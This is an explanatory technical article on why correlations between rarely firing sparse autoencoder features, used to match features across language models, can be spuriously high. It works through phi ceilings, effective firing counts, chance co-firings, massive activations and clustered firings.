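# Estimating correlations between rarely firing sparse autoencoder features from a limited number of tokens

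## Sparse features, firing rates and how features are matched across models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that expresses a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Interpretability researchers mostly use SAEs to study the inside of one model at a time, but they also use them to compare models. They run two models on the same text, record how strongly each feature is active on each token, and correlate the records across models. If a feature in one model rises and falls together with a feature in the other, they infer that both models have learned the same thing. For features that are often active, the correlation is based on many events. But most features are rarely active, many of them only a few times in the whole sample, and a correlation computed from a few events can be very high by chance.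 The reliability of a correlation therefore depends on how often the two features are active and how much text the researchers ran.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. Researchers usually take these from the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared channel that the model's components read from and add their outputs to.

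The individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

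Write *x* for the activations of one token, a vector of *D* numbers. The SAE's encoder turns it into a vector of *F* feature activations, with *F* much larger than *D*, and its decoder turns these back into an approximation of *x*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Entry *i* of *f(x)* is the activation of feature *i* on this token, and column *i* of the decoder matrix is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* so that the approximation is close to *x* while nearly all entries of *f(x)* are zero. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses *D* = 768 and *F* = 24,576.

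SAEs differ mainly in how they keep those entries at zero. In the oldest type, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values by zero, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Penalizing the number of active features would encourage sparsity more directly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that number has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The penalty used instead also shrinks the activations of features that should be active.

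Instead of using the penalty, TopK SAEs keep the *K* largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues applied this rule to large language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Its drawback is that an uninformative token gets as many features as an informative one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed the rule by keeping the *n* × *K* largest activations across a batch of *n* tokens. One of their SAEs then used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Because a token's features should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, they switched after training to a fixed threshold, setting activations below it to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

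A feature *fires* on a token when its activation there is above zero, so firing counts depend partly on the sparsity rule. Under plain TopK, a feature can fail to fire merely because *K* others were stronger on the same token. Partly for this reason, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, convert their TopK SAEs to a threshold after training, so that whether a feature fires doesn't depend on how strong the others are.

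### How often features fire

A feature's firing rate is the long-run share of tokens on which it fires. The average rate over a dictionary is the average number of features active per token divided by the size of the dictionary. *Llama Scope* is a suite of 256 SAEs for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, in two widths, both with 50 features active per token (*K* = 50). The average feature fires about once in 655 tokens in the narrower dictionaries, which have 32,768 features, and about once in 2,600 in the wider ones, which have 131,072. Consistent with this, He et al. observed that the whole distribution of firing rates shifts lower as the dictionary widens.

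Individual features can fire far more or far less often than the average. The most active are those that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls dense, which fire on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Some of them track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant nearly everywhere. He and colleagues aimed for fewer than 2 percent of the features in the dictionary to fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. Features tied to a particular kind of text fire less often. Bricken and colleagues describe one that fires on 0.02 percent of tokens, mostly on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations.

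Firing rates vary so widely that a histogram needs a logarithmic axis to show them all. In one of the larger dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, the rates cluster around two values, one near 1 in 100,000 and the other near 1 in 10 million. The dense features fire more than a million times as often as those in the lower cluster. Some features do not fire at all on any sample of practical size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The features that did not fire over 10 million tokens made up about 2 percent of the dictionary with 1 million features, 35 percent of the one with 4 million and 65 percent of the one with 34 million.

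Many features fire rarely partly because the concepts they represent are rare in language. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, by default gives its features firing rates that follow a power law in their rank, on the grounds that concepts in natural data do too. If the rate is inversely proportional to rank, the 10,000th most common feature fires 10,000 times less often than the most common one. A wider dictionary can include more of these rare features. For example, He et al. found a Brexit feature in a wide dictionary, while the closest feature in narrower ones was a general one for historical movements.

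Some features in the tail are not rare concepts, however. In the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, almost all features in the cluster around 1 in 100,000 made sense on inspection, but almost none in the cluster around 1 in 10 million did. They suspect that the lower cluster is a by-product of SAE training. Firing statistics from a small sample cannot separate the two groups. Over 100,000 tokens, He and colleagues consider it acceptable for around 10 percent of features to stay silent, noting that these include both very rare features and failures of training. If a feature's true rate is 1 in 100,000 and its firings are independent, it has a 37 percent chance of staying silent over that many tokens.

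### Matching features between two models

Dictionaries do not share a numbering of features, so feature 512 in one has nothing to do with feature 512 in another. The two features' directions also lie in different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions. Both models can process the same text, however, and the standard procedure uses this to match features.

1. Run both models on the same sample of *N* tokens.
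2. Pass the activations of each model through its own SAE and store the results in two tables. Each table has one row per token and one column per feature, and nearly all its entries are zero.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between every column of the first table and every column of the second.
4. For each feature of the first model, keep the feature of the second model with the highest correlation. This is its *best match*.

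With *a* for the activations of feature *i* in the first model, *b* for those of feature *j* in the second, and bars for averages over the sample, the correlation and the best-match score are

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_{ti}-\bar a_i)(b_{tj}-\bar b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{ti}-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_{tj}-\bar b_j)^2}}, \qquad m_i = \max_j\, r_{ij}$$

where *t* runs over the *N* tokens. A feature that never fires in the sample makes the denominator zero, and then it has no correlation with anything.

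Wang and colleagues ran this procedure on 1 million tokens of web text to compare Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with a similar-sized model that uses the newer Mamba architecture. They had an SAE for each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of the Mamba model's 24 layers. Each Pythia feature therefore had 589,824 candidate matches, and the full comparison involved about 174 billion correlations. The size of the search matters because the procedure returns only the maximum correlation.

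The matching runs in one direction, so the best match of feature *i* may itself have a better partner elsewhere in the first model, and several features can share one best match. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) reports results both with and without these many-to-one pairs. It compares only models with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise the rows of the two tables do not line up. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction in its own setting by cutting each model's token stream into windows that contain the same text and reading the activations at the last token of each window.

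A high best match suggests that both models have learned the feature. Bricken and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their random seed, and they regard such recurrence as evidence that features are "real", or at least reproducible, rather than an accident of one run of dictionary training. They also found that features that fire on the same tokens tend to help predict the same next tokens. Wang and colleagues treat the matches as evidence about whether findings on Transformers will carry over to other architectures. Matching could also save work, because a feature that recurs across models would need to be described only once.

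Bricken and colleagues suggest that when a feature's best match has a low correlation, the two dictionaries may have divided the same concept differently, or the models may have learned different things. Both explanations assume that the estimated correlation is roughly accurate, which requires a sample with enough firings.

### Ten tokens and two features

This example uses a sample of ten tokens (*N* = 10) and one feature from each model. Both features seem related to transport. Feature A has a mean of 0.5 and feature B a mean of 0.4. The last column shows the product of the two features' deviations from their means, and the numerator of the Pearson correlation is the sum of these products.

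| Token | Feature A (model 1) | Feature B (model 2) | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| bridge | 2 | 3 | 3.9 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| shut | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| so | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| tunnel | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| took | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| traffic | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The *firing count* *n* is the number of tokens in the sample on which a feature fires. It is 3 for A and 2 for B. Dividing *n* by *N* gives an estimate of the feature's firing rate *p*, which is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. The *co-firing count* *k* is the number of tokens on which both features fire. Here it is 2, because both fire on "bridge" and "tunnel".

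The products in the last column add up to 6.0. For the denominator, the squared deviations of A add up to 6.5 and those of B to 8.4. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{6.0}{\sqrt{6.5 \times 8.4}} = \frac{6.0}{7.39} \approx 0.81$$

This would usually count as a good match, but "bridge" alone contributes 3.9 of the 6.0 in the numerator, and ten tokens are too few to conclude much about two language models.

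Real samples are far longer, but real features also fire far more rarely than A and B, and the expected firing count is the product of sample length and firing rate, *N* × *p*. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is not unusual. A feature with that rate would belong to the interpretable cluster of Bricken and colleagues, and the average rate is even lower in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, where fewer than 300 of 34 million features are active on an average token. In a sample of 30,000 tokens, a feature with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has an expected firing count of 0.3. If its firings are independent, it has a 74 percent chance of not firing at all, a 22 percent chance of firing exactly once, and less than a 4 percent chance of firing more often. In six out of seven samples where it fires, its correlation with every feature of the other model therefore depends on a single token.

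## What a correlation between two rarely firing features measures

The Pearson formula sums over all *N* tokens of a sample. For two rare features, however, only the tokens on which at least one of them fires have any noticeable effect on the result. This becomes visible when one multiplies out the brackets in the formula:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t - N\bar a\,\bar b}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2 - N\bar a^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2 - N\bar b^2}}$$

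A token on which neither feature fires adds zero to all three sums. It enters only through *N* and the means, and the terms with means in them shrink towards zero as silent tokens accumulate. Without those terms,

$$r \approx \frac{\sum_{\text{co-firing } t} a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two activation series, treated as vectors with *N* entries. Only the *k* tokens on which both features fire contribute to the numerator. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and every firing of a feature adds to its vector's length, so a token on which only one feature fires lowers *r*. Ognev and colleagues keep the zeros in their correlations because a feature that fires in one model and not in the other is a real disagreement, and dropping those positions would hide it.

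### How close Pearson comes to the cosine

Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, derived the exact link between the two measures. For each series, take the squared sum of its activations divided by the sum of their squares, and call this *s*. It is never larger than the firing count, and equals it when all firings are equally strong. Then

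$$r = \frac{\cos - \sqrt{s_A s_B}/N}{\sqrt{(1-s_A/N)(1-s_B/N)}}$$

In an application to citation analysis, the "features" were 24 authors and the "tokens" were 279 papers. Each author appeared in 18 to 64 of the papers, which is dense for SAE features. A cosine of 0.5 corresponded to a Pearson correlation between about 0.36 and 0.46. For two features that each fire once in 10,000 tokens, the cosine and the Pearson correlation differ by at most about 0.0001.

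The transport features from the ten-token example show the convergence. Their cosine is 8/√90, or 0.843, and their Pearson correlation was 0.81. Adding 990 tokens on which neither feature fires makes the sample a hundred times longer and raises the correlation to 0.843, but it adds no information about whether the two features match. A million more such tokens would leave the correlation at 0.843.

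*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares the sparse features of two models with an uncentred cosine and calls the result a correlation. The cosine is close to the Pearson correlation when features fire rarely, but it can be much larger when they fire often. For example, two features that fire independently, each on half of all tokens and always at the same strength, have a Pearson correlation of zero and a cosine of 0.5.

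### The two-by-two table

Setting aside how strongly features fire, each token falls into one of four groups, and a table with two rows and two columns holds everything there is to know about the pair. Here both features fire on 100 tokens out of a million and co-fire on 80:

| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| A silent | 20 | 999,880 | 999,900 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

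The Pearson correlation of two such yes/no series is called the phi coefficient, and *smartcor* (2026) includes a proof that the two are equal. With *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> for the firing counts,

$$\phi = \frac{Nk - n_A n_B}{\sqrt{n_A (N-n_A)\, n_B (N-n_B)}} \;\approx\; \frac{k}{\sqrt{n_A n_B}}$$

The approximation holds when both firing counts are small compared with *N* and the co-firing count is well above *n*<sub>A</sub>*n*<sub>B</sub>/*N*, the count expected if the features fired independently. In the table, the expected count is 0.01. The exact formula gives 79,990,000 / 99,990,000 = 0.79998, and the approximation gives 80/100 = 0.8. With the same firings in a sample of 10,000 tokens, phi would be 0.798.

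B fires on *k*/*n*<sub>A</sub> of the tokens where A fires, and A fires on *k*/*n*<sub>B</sub> of the tokens where B fires. The approximate form of phi is the geometric mean of these two shares. It does not include the large count of tokens where neither feature fires.

Phi can barely go below zero for rarely firing features. Two features that never co-fire have a phi of about minus the geometric mean of their firing rates, which is −0.0001 for two features in the table's range, so a phi near zero is consistent with anything from independence to never co-firing. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) computed phi for all of the roughly 209 million pairs of features within an SAE for GPT-2 large, using 35 million tokens. About 76 percent of the pairs had a negative phi, but the median was only −0.0005.

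To fill in the table, one must decide what counts as a firing. Levinson's SAEs use BatchTopK, so he replaced the batch rule with a fixed threshold for each feature that matched the feature's usual firing rate as closely as possible.

Pearson correlation can differ a good deal from phi because it also takes into account how strongly the features fire. Suppose two features fire on exactly the same tokens, so that phi is 1, but their strengths on those tokens are independent. If both strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many weak firings and a few strong ones, the expected Pearson correlation is only about 0.5.

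### The ceiling when firing counts differ

The co-firing count cannot exceed the smaller of the two firing counts. If A is the rarer feature and fires only where B does, then *k* = *n*<sub>A</sub>, and phi takes its largest possible value:

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{n_A\,(N-n_B)}{n_B\,(N-n_A)}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{n_A}{n_B}}$$

*A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) gives the same bound in terms of probabilities and credits it to Emrich and Piedmonte, who published it in 1991. For rare features it works out as follows:

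| Firing count of A as a share of B's | Highest possible phi |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 1/10 | 0.32 |
| 1/100 | 0.10 |

If a feature fires on a quarter of the tokens where another feature fires, and on no others, the two have a phi of 0.5. Researchers who count only matches above 0.7 exclude every pair whose firing counts differ by more than about a factor of two, even when one feature fires only on tokens where the other does.

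Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, regard this ceiling as a serious defect. In their example, the Leicester smallpox epidemic of 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, as did 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. Phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, but it could not have exceeded 0.28 given how many patients were vaccinated and how many died. Cole's coefficient, which divides the covariance by the largest value those totals allow, is 0.83. The authors conclude that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, but is a poor measure of how strongly one depends on the other.

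This is partly an advantage for matching features. Someone who asks whether two models have learned the same feature wants to know whether the two events coincide, and a feature for potatoes is not the same as a feature for food. It becomes a problem when a researcher takes a low correlation to mean that the other model has nothing corresponding to the feature.

With real activations, the ceiling depends on strengths as well as counts. It is the square root of the share of B's summed squared activations that falls on tokens where A fires. Suppose B fires on 400 tokens, with strength 3 on the 100 tokens where A also fires and strength 1 on the other 300. Those 100 tokens account for 900 of B's summed squared activations of 1,200, so the Pearson correlation can reach 0.87, while phi cannot exceed 0.5. A broad feature that responds most strongly to one narrow topic can therefore look like a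 match for a feature that fires only on that topic.

### Feature splitting

Nested features are common because of *feature splitting*, in which one dictionary has a single broad feature where another has several narrow ones. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a low best match may mean that two dictionaries divided the same concept differently, and the ceiling on phi shows how low that match can be. If a broad feature splits into *m* narrow ones that fire equally often and never together, each has a phi of about 1/√*m* with the broad feature. This is 0.58 for three narrow features and 0.32 for ten.

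Levinson trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, one in the ordinary way and one with a penalty meant to discourage features that blend several concepts, and computed phi between their features. The ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "let", while the other had three: one for suggestions ("Let's go"), one for moving a discussion along ("Let me now turn to") and one for granting permission. Their phi values with the ordinary SAE's "let" feature were 0.69, 0.49 and 0.44, respectively.

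The square of a feature's phi with the broad feature is a lower bound on the share of the broad feature's firings that it covers. For features that never fire together, these squares can add up to no more than about 1. For the word "let", the squares for the three narrow features add up to 0.90, so if those features don't overlap, they account for at least 90 percent of the broad feature's firings. A threshold of 0.7 would still leave the broad feature without a match. For the word "too", the two narrow features have phi values of 0.71 and 0.80, whose squares add up to 1.14, so the two must fire together on some tokens. The split is therefore less clean than their descriptions ("excessively" and "also") suggest.

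Levinson's lowest value comes from the larger model Gemma 2 9B, where a feature for the Adobe Flash software had a phi of only 0.17 with a broad feature for "flash". If the Adobe feature fires only where the broad one does, it fires about 3 percent as often. Levinson attributes the low value to how rarely this sense occurs, but elsewhere he argues that changes in firing rates alone cannot change phi, because the formula divides by a term computed from those rates. This is true for independent features, whose phi is zero at any firing rate, but not for nested ones.

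It is less clear than it used to be how much splitting to expect. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, and checked which features of a smaller dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary for the same model. At a Pearson threshold of 0.7, 60 percent of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had such a match for one model and 66 percent for the other. Many broad features therefore remain alongside narrower ones. The largest dictionary for Google's embedding model contained more than 114,000 pairs of a parent and a child feature, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. But the other 34 to 40 percent of features lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary, and they would include any feature that had split into three equal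 parts without the broad version surviving.

Peng and colleagues also followed a feature for text beginning with the letter *a*. In the smallest dictionary, it fired on 96 percent of the inputs beginning with *ab*. In a dictionary four times as large, the corresponding feature fired on 24 percent of them, because a separate *ab* feature fired instead. In still larger dictionaries, a feature for the whole letter returned. The drop disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features per input as the largest ones, so they suspect that too strict a limit on active features causes much of the splitting.

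This kind of loss pushes correlations below the ceiling set by the features' firing rates. When a narrow feature fires a quarter as often as a broad one, phi is 0.5 if the broad feature fires on all of the narrow one's tokens, and 0.125 if it fires on only a quarter of them.

### The effective firing count

The firing count itself can overstate how many events a correlation rests on, because strong firings count for more than weak ones. Give each token a weight equal to its share of the feature's summed squared activations, and write *w* for the weights of feature A and *v* for those of feature B. The sparse form of the Pearson correlation is then

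$$r \approx \sum_t \sqrt{w_t\, v_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{a_t^2}{\sum_u a_u^2}$$

The *effective firing count* is the number of equally strong firings that would spread the weight as widely:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t w_t^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_t a_t^2\right)^2}{\sum_t a_t^4}$$

This ratio equals *n* when all *n* firings are equally strong and is close to 1 when one firing is far stronger than the rest. Physicists use it to measure how widely a wave function spreads over space, and *kdotpy* (2024), which describes a program for simulating semiconductors, defines it in this form.

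In the ten-token example, feature A has three firings and an effective count of 2.5, and feature B has two firings and an effective count of 1.2, because "bridge" holds 90 percent of its weight. The gap can be much wider for features with more firings. A feature that fires 99 times with strength 1 and once with strength 10 has an effective count of 3.9. If two such features co-fire only on the token where both are strongest, phi is 0.01 but the Pearson correlation is 0.50. Even with exponentially distributed strengths, which are less extreme, the effective count is about a sixth of the firing count.

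Silent tokens change neither sum in the definition, so running more text raises the effective count only if the feature fires again. The effective count also appears in the sampling error of *r*. The large-sample variance of a Pearson correlation depends on the fourth moments of the data, which are averages of fourth powers and similar products (*Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024, sets the derivation as an exercise). For a rare feature, the term involving its own fourth moment is proportional to 1/*n*<sub>eff</sub> and does not depend on *N*. If firings are independent from token to token, the full formula gives a standard error of about 0.03 for the pair in the two-by-two table. The usual shortcut for normally distributed data, (1 − *r*²)/√*N*, gives 0.0004, which is too small by a factor of more than 80.

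Statisticians usually describe such data by their kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and about 10,000 for a feature with 100 equal firings in a million tokens. For rare features, the effective firing count is approximately *N* divided by the kurtosis. Zhou and Wright (2014), in *Hypothesis testing at the extremes*, studied how *r* varies when one of the two series is shuffled at random, which destroys any real relation. The variance of *r* is then 1/(*N* − 1) for any data, but its fourth moment depends on the kurtosis of both series. A long sample therefore makes chance correlations small on average, but the size of the rare large ones depends on how few firings each feature has.

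## How unrelated rare features come to correlate almost perfectly

Suppose two unrelated features each fire on exactly one token in a sample of *N* tokens. If these *single-firing features* fire on different tokens, their Pearson correlation is −1/(*N* − 1), which is practically zero. If they fire on the same token, it is exactly 1, however strongly each fires, because their activations then differ only in scale, which correlation ignores. When each feature's token is drawn at random from the sample, they fire on the same token with probability 1/*N*.

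A 1 in 30,000 chance is negligible for one pair of features measured on 30,000 tokens. But two dictionaries of 16,384 features each form 268 million pairs, and the matching procedure keeps the highest correlation for each feature.

### The same spread with a longer tail

One might expect chance correlations between rare features to vary more than those between common ones. Measured by the standard deviation, they don't. For two single-firing features, the average of *r* over random placements is zero, and its variance is

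$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\cdot 1^2 + \frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{(N-1)^2} = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

This agrees with the general result of Zhou and Wright for shuffled series. To see why the firing rate drops out, subtract the mean from each series and scale it to length 1, and call the results *u* and *v*. After a shuffle π, the correlation is the sum of *u*<sub>t</sub>*v*<sub>π(t)</sub> over all tokens. The average of a squared entry of *v* is 1/*N*. Because the entries of *v* add up to zero, the average product of two different entries is −1/(*N*(*N* − 1)). The same reasoning applies to *u*, whose products over all pairs of different tokens add up to −1. Therefore

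$$E[r^2] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t u_t^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{t\neq s} u_t u_s = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N(N-1)} = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

With 30,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the estimated correlation between two unrelated features is 0.0058, whether the features fire on one token or on half of them.

The tail of the distribution changes as features become rarer. The table shows this for two unrelated features with equal firing counts and equally strong firings in a sample of 30,000 tokens.

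| Firing count of each feature | Chance of at least one co-firing | *r* with one co-firing | Same value in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 1.00 | 173 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.10 | 17 |
| 100 | 28% | 0.007 | 1.2 |

One co-firing is unremarkable when two unrelated features each fire 100 times. When each fires only once, *r* is nearly always slightly below zero and very occasionally 1, and those rare cases supply almost all of the variance. Under a normal distribution, a correlation of 1 would be 173 standard deviations from the mean and have a probability below 10<sup>−6,500</sup>, but its true probability is 1 in 30,000.

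The difference in tails matters because the search picks each feature's most correlated candidate. If a feature fires on thousands of tokens and has 16,384 unrelated candidates that also fire on thousands, its highest correlation is typically about four standard deviations, or 0.02, which is too low to be mistaken for a match. If a feature fires only once and many of its unrelated candidates also fire only once, there is a fair chance that its highest correlation is exactly 1.

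### How many perfect pairs to expect by chance

For their comparisons of Gemma models, Lan and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features and 150 texts of up to 150 tokens, or 22,500 tokens in all. Suppose that a tenth of the features in each dictionary, 1,638 of them, fire exactly once in such a sample, on random and independent tokens. The expected number of perfectly correlated pairs is then

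$$\frac{1{,}638 \times 1{,}638}{22{,}500} \approx 119$$

About 7 percent of the single-firing features in either dictionary would have a best match of 1 with an unrelated feature.

These counts are illustrative because they assume that a tenth of features fire exactly once, a share Lan and colleagues did not measure. A tenth is a reasonable order of magnitude, though. If firing rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, about 11 percent of features would fire exactly once in 22,500 tokens.

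The expected number of perfect pairs falls sharply when features fire more than once. There are 253 million ways to choose two tokens out of 22,500, so if the 1,638 features in each dictionary all fired twice, the expected number of pairs with identical firings would be 0.01. With three firings it would be about one in a million. The same is true of the much larger search by Wang and colleagues, which computed 174 billion correlations on 1 million tokens. If a tenth of the features on each side fired once, chance alone would produce about 1,700 perfect pairs, but only 0.003 if they fired twice. Independent placement therefore explains false perfect matches only between features that fire once or, much less often, twice.

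Unrelated features can also have a high but imperfect correlation by chance. If one feature fires only once, on one of the two tokens where another fires, phi is 0.71, just above the common threshold of 0.7. This happens with probability 2/*N*. If the second dictionary also had 1,638 features that fire twice, there would be about 240 such pairs in addition to the 119 perfect ones.

Ognev and colleagues require both features to fire at least 10 times when they look for best matches between separately trained dictionaries. This eliminates practically every false match that arises when the features fire independently. Lan and colleagues use a less effective check on the tokens themselves, keeping only pairs that share a keyword among the five tokens on which each feature is most active. If two features each fire once and have a correlation of 1, they fire on the same token. Such a pair passes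 the check when the top tokens come from the same sample as the correlation, unless that token is on the exclusion list.

The calculation so far gives every token the same chance of attracting a firing, which is optimistic, because some tokens activate far more features than others. If a feature's single firing lands on token *t* with probability π<sub>t</sub>, and these probabilities are the same in both models, two unrelated features coincide with probability

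$$\sum_t \pi_t^2$$

This equals 1/*N* when all tokens are equally likely and is larger otherwise. If half of all single firings fell on 1 percent of the tokens, it would be 25 times as large, and the 119 perfect pairs would become about 3,000. The features would then fire together because both models behave unusually on the same tokens. This can also produce false matches between features that fire many more times.

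### One dominant activation

A feature can fire many times and still behave like a single-firing feature. Take two features with 50 firings each. Of these, 49 have strength 1 and fall on different tokens for the two features, and one has strength 50 and falls on a token they share. The sum of squared activations is 2,500 + 49 for each feature, and the only product in the numerator is 50 × 50, so

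$$r \approx \frac{2{,}500}{2{,}549} \approx 0.98$$

Both features fire on one token, and only one of them fires on each of 98 others. Their *Jaccard index*, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does, is 1/99, or about 0.01, and their phi is 0.02. Removing the shared token would leave a correlation slightly below zero. Each feature's effective firing count is 1.04, which describes the situation much better than the count of 50.

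A weaker shared firing would still produce a high correlation, 0.89 at strength 20 and 0.71 at strength 11. In general, if one shared token accounts for a fraction *w* of each feature's total squared activation, it contributes *w* to the correlation, however many other firings there are. Requiring at least 10 or even 50 firings does not prevent this. Such a token has a different effect on measures that use only whether features fire, or only the order of their strengths.

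If the dominant firings of two features fell on random tokens, they would coincide with probability 1/*N*, as single firings do. In language models, the probability is higher. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models with massive activations, unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. In the middle layers of these models, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance of the activations lay along a single direction. An SAE's encoder multiplies the activations by fixed weights, so a feature whose encoder direction aligns even slightly with that direction can fire far more strongly on one of these tokens than on any other.

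The features that fire on tokens with massive activations are also poor candidates for matching. In TopK SAEs for three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features active on these tokens were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. Many different combinations of features can rebuild one direction equally well, so each training run learned a different combination. Delisle and Tan compared features across runs by their decoder directions and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some feature of the other run was at least 0.7. In nearly every model, only 0 to 2.6 percent of the features with intermediate alignment were shared. Activation correlation could still pair these features because of the tokens on which they all fire.

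The size of the outliers depends on the preprocessing. The training procedure for Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models, first drops tokens with extreme activations. Delisle and Tan tried to reproduce this with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. Each cutoff removed about 0.8 percent of the tokens in the early and middle layers, so the extreme tokens are clearly separate from the rest. A sample of 22,500 tokens would contain about 180 of them. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 instead rescale each token's activations, so no token can be much larger than the others.

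### Firings that come in clusters

A feature's firings in text are often not independent, so fifty firings can provide less evidence than fifty independent observations would. A single coincidence can make two unrelated features fire together on dozens or hundreds of tokens.

Repeated text is the simplest case. Suppose a licence notice of 300 tokens appears 20 times in a sample. A feature that fires only on one token of the notice has a firing count of 20, provided the text before the notice doesn't change its response. Two unrelated features like this fire on the same token with probability 1/300. When they do, phi is 1 with 20 firings each, and the Pearson correlation is close to 1 if their strengths vary little between copies. With 50 such features in each dictionary, about eight pairs would match perfectly. The effective firing count doesn't help detect these matches, because the firings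 are about equally strong.

Shorter repetitions are very common. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) counted short sequences of tokens in OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that Lan and colleagues sampled, and found many that were more than a million times as frequent as an arbitrary sequence. Two features that respond to different aspects of the same stock phrase will therefore tend to fire together.

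Features that fire in bursts within a document can also come to correlate by chance. Many features respond to a kind of text rather than to a word, and they fire on token after token while the passage lasts. Bricken and colleagues describe features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in their training data, so a sample of 22,500 tokens would contain about 29 Arabic tokens on average. But if the sample consisted of 150 texts of 150 tokens each, and Arabic appeared only in texts written entirely in that script, more than 80 percent of samples would contain no Arabic, and most of the others would contain one Arabic text. If that text were also the only court judgment in the sample, a feature for Arabic script and a feature for court judgments could fire on nearly the same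 tokens.

Suppose 30,000 tokens are divided into 100 texts of 300, and each of two unrelated features fires on a random 80 percent of the tokens in one random text. Each feature fires 240 times, and the chance that both fire in the same text is 1 in 100. If they do, they fire together on about 192 tokens, which gives a phi of 0.80. If each dictionary had 100 such features, about 100 of the 10,000 pairs would reach this level by chance. The Pearson correlation would be similar if the features fired with steady strength, and lower if their strengths varied independently.

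Shuffling individual tokens would not reveal the problem, because it breaks up the bursts. After shuffling, 192 co-firings out of 240 look almost impossible, but in this model they occur in one of every 100 pairs. A sound estimate of the sample size has to take into account that the independent events here are the texts.

Special tokens also produce clusters. Many models process each text with a special token at the start. A model that processes text from left to right has no earlier text to draw on there, so its activations on that token are always the same. A feature that fires only on this token therefore fires once in every text in the sample, always at the same strength. Any two such features, even from different models, have a correlation of exactly 1.

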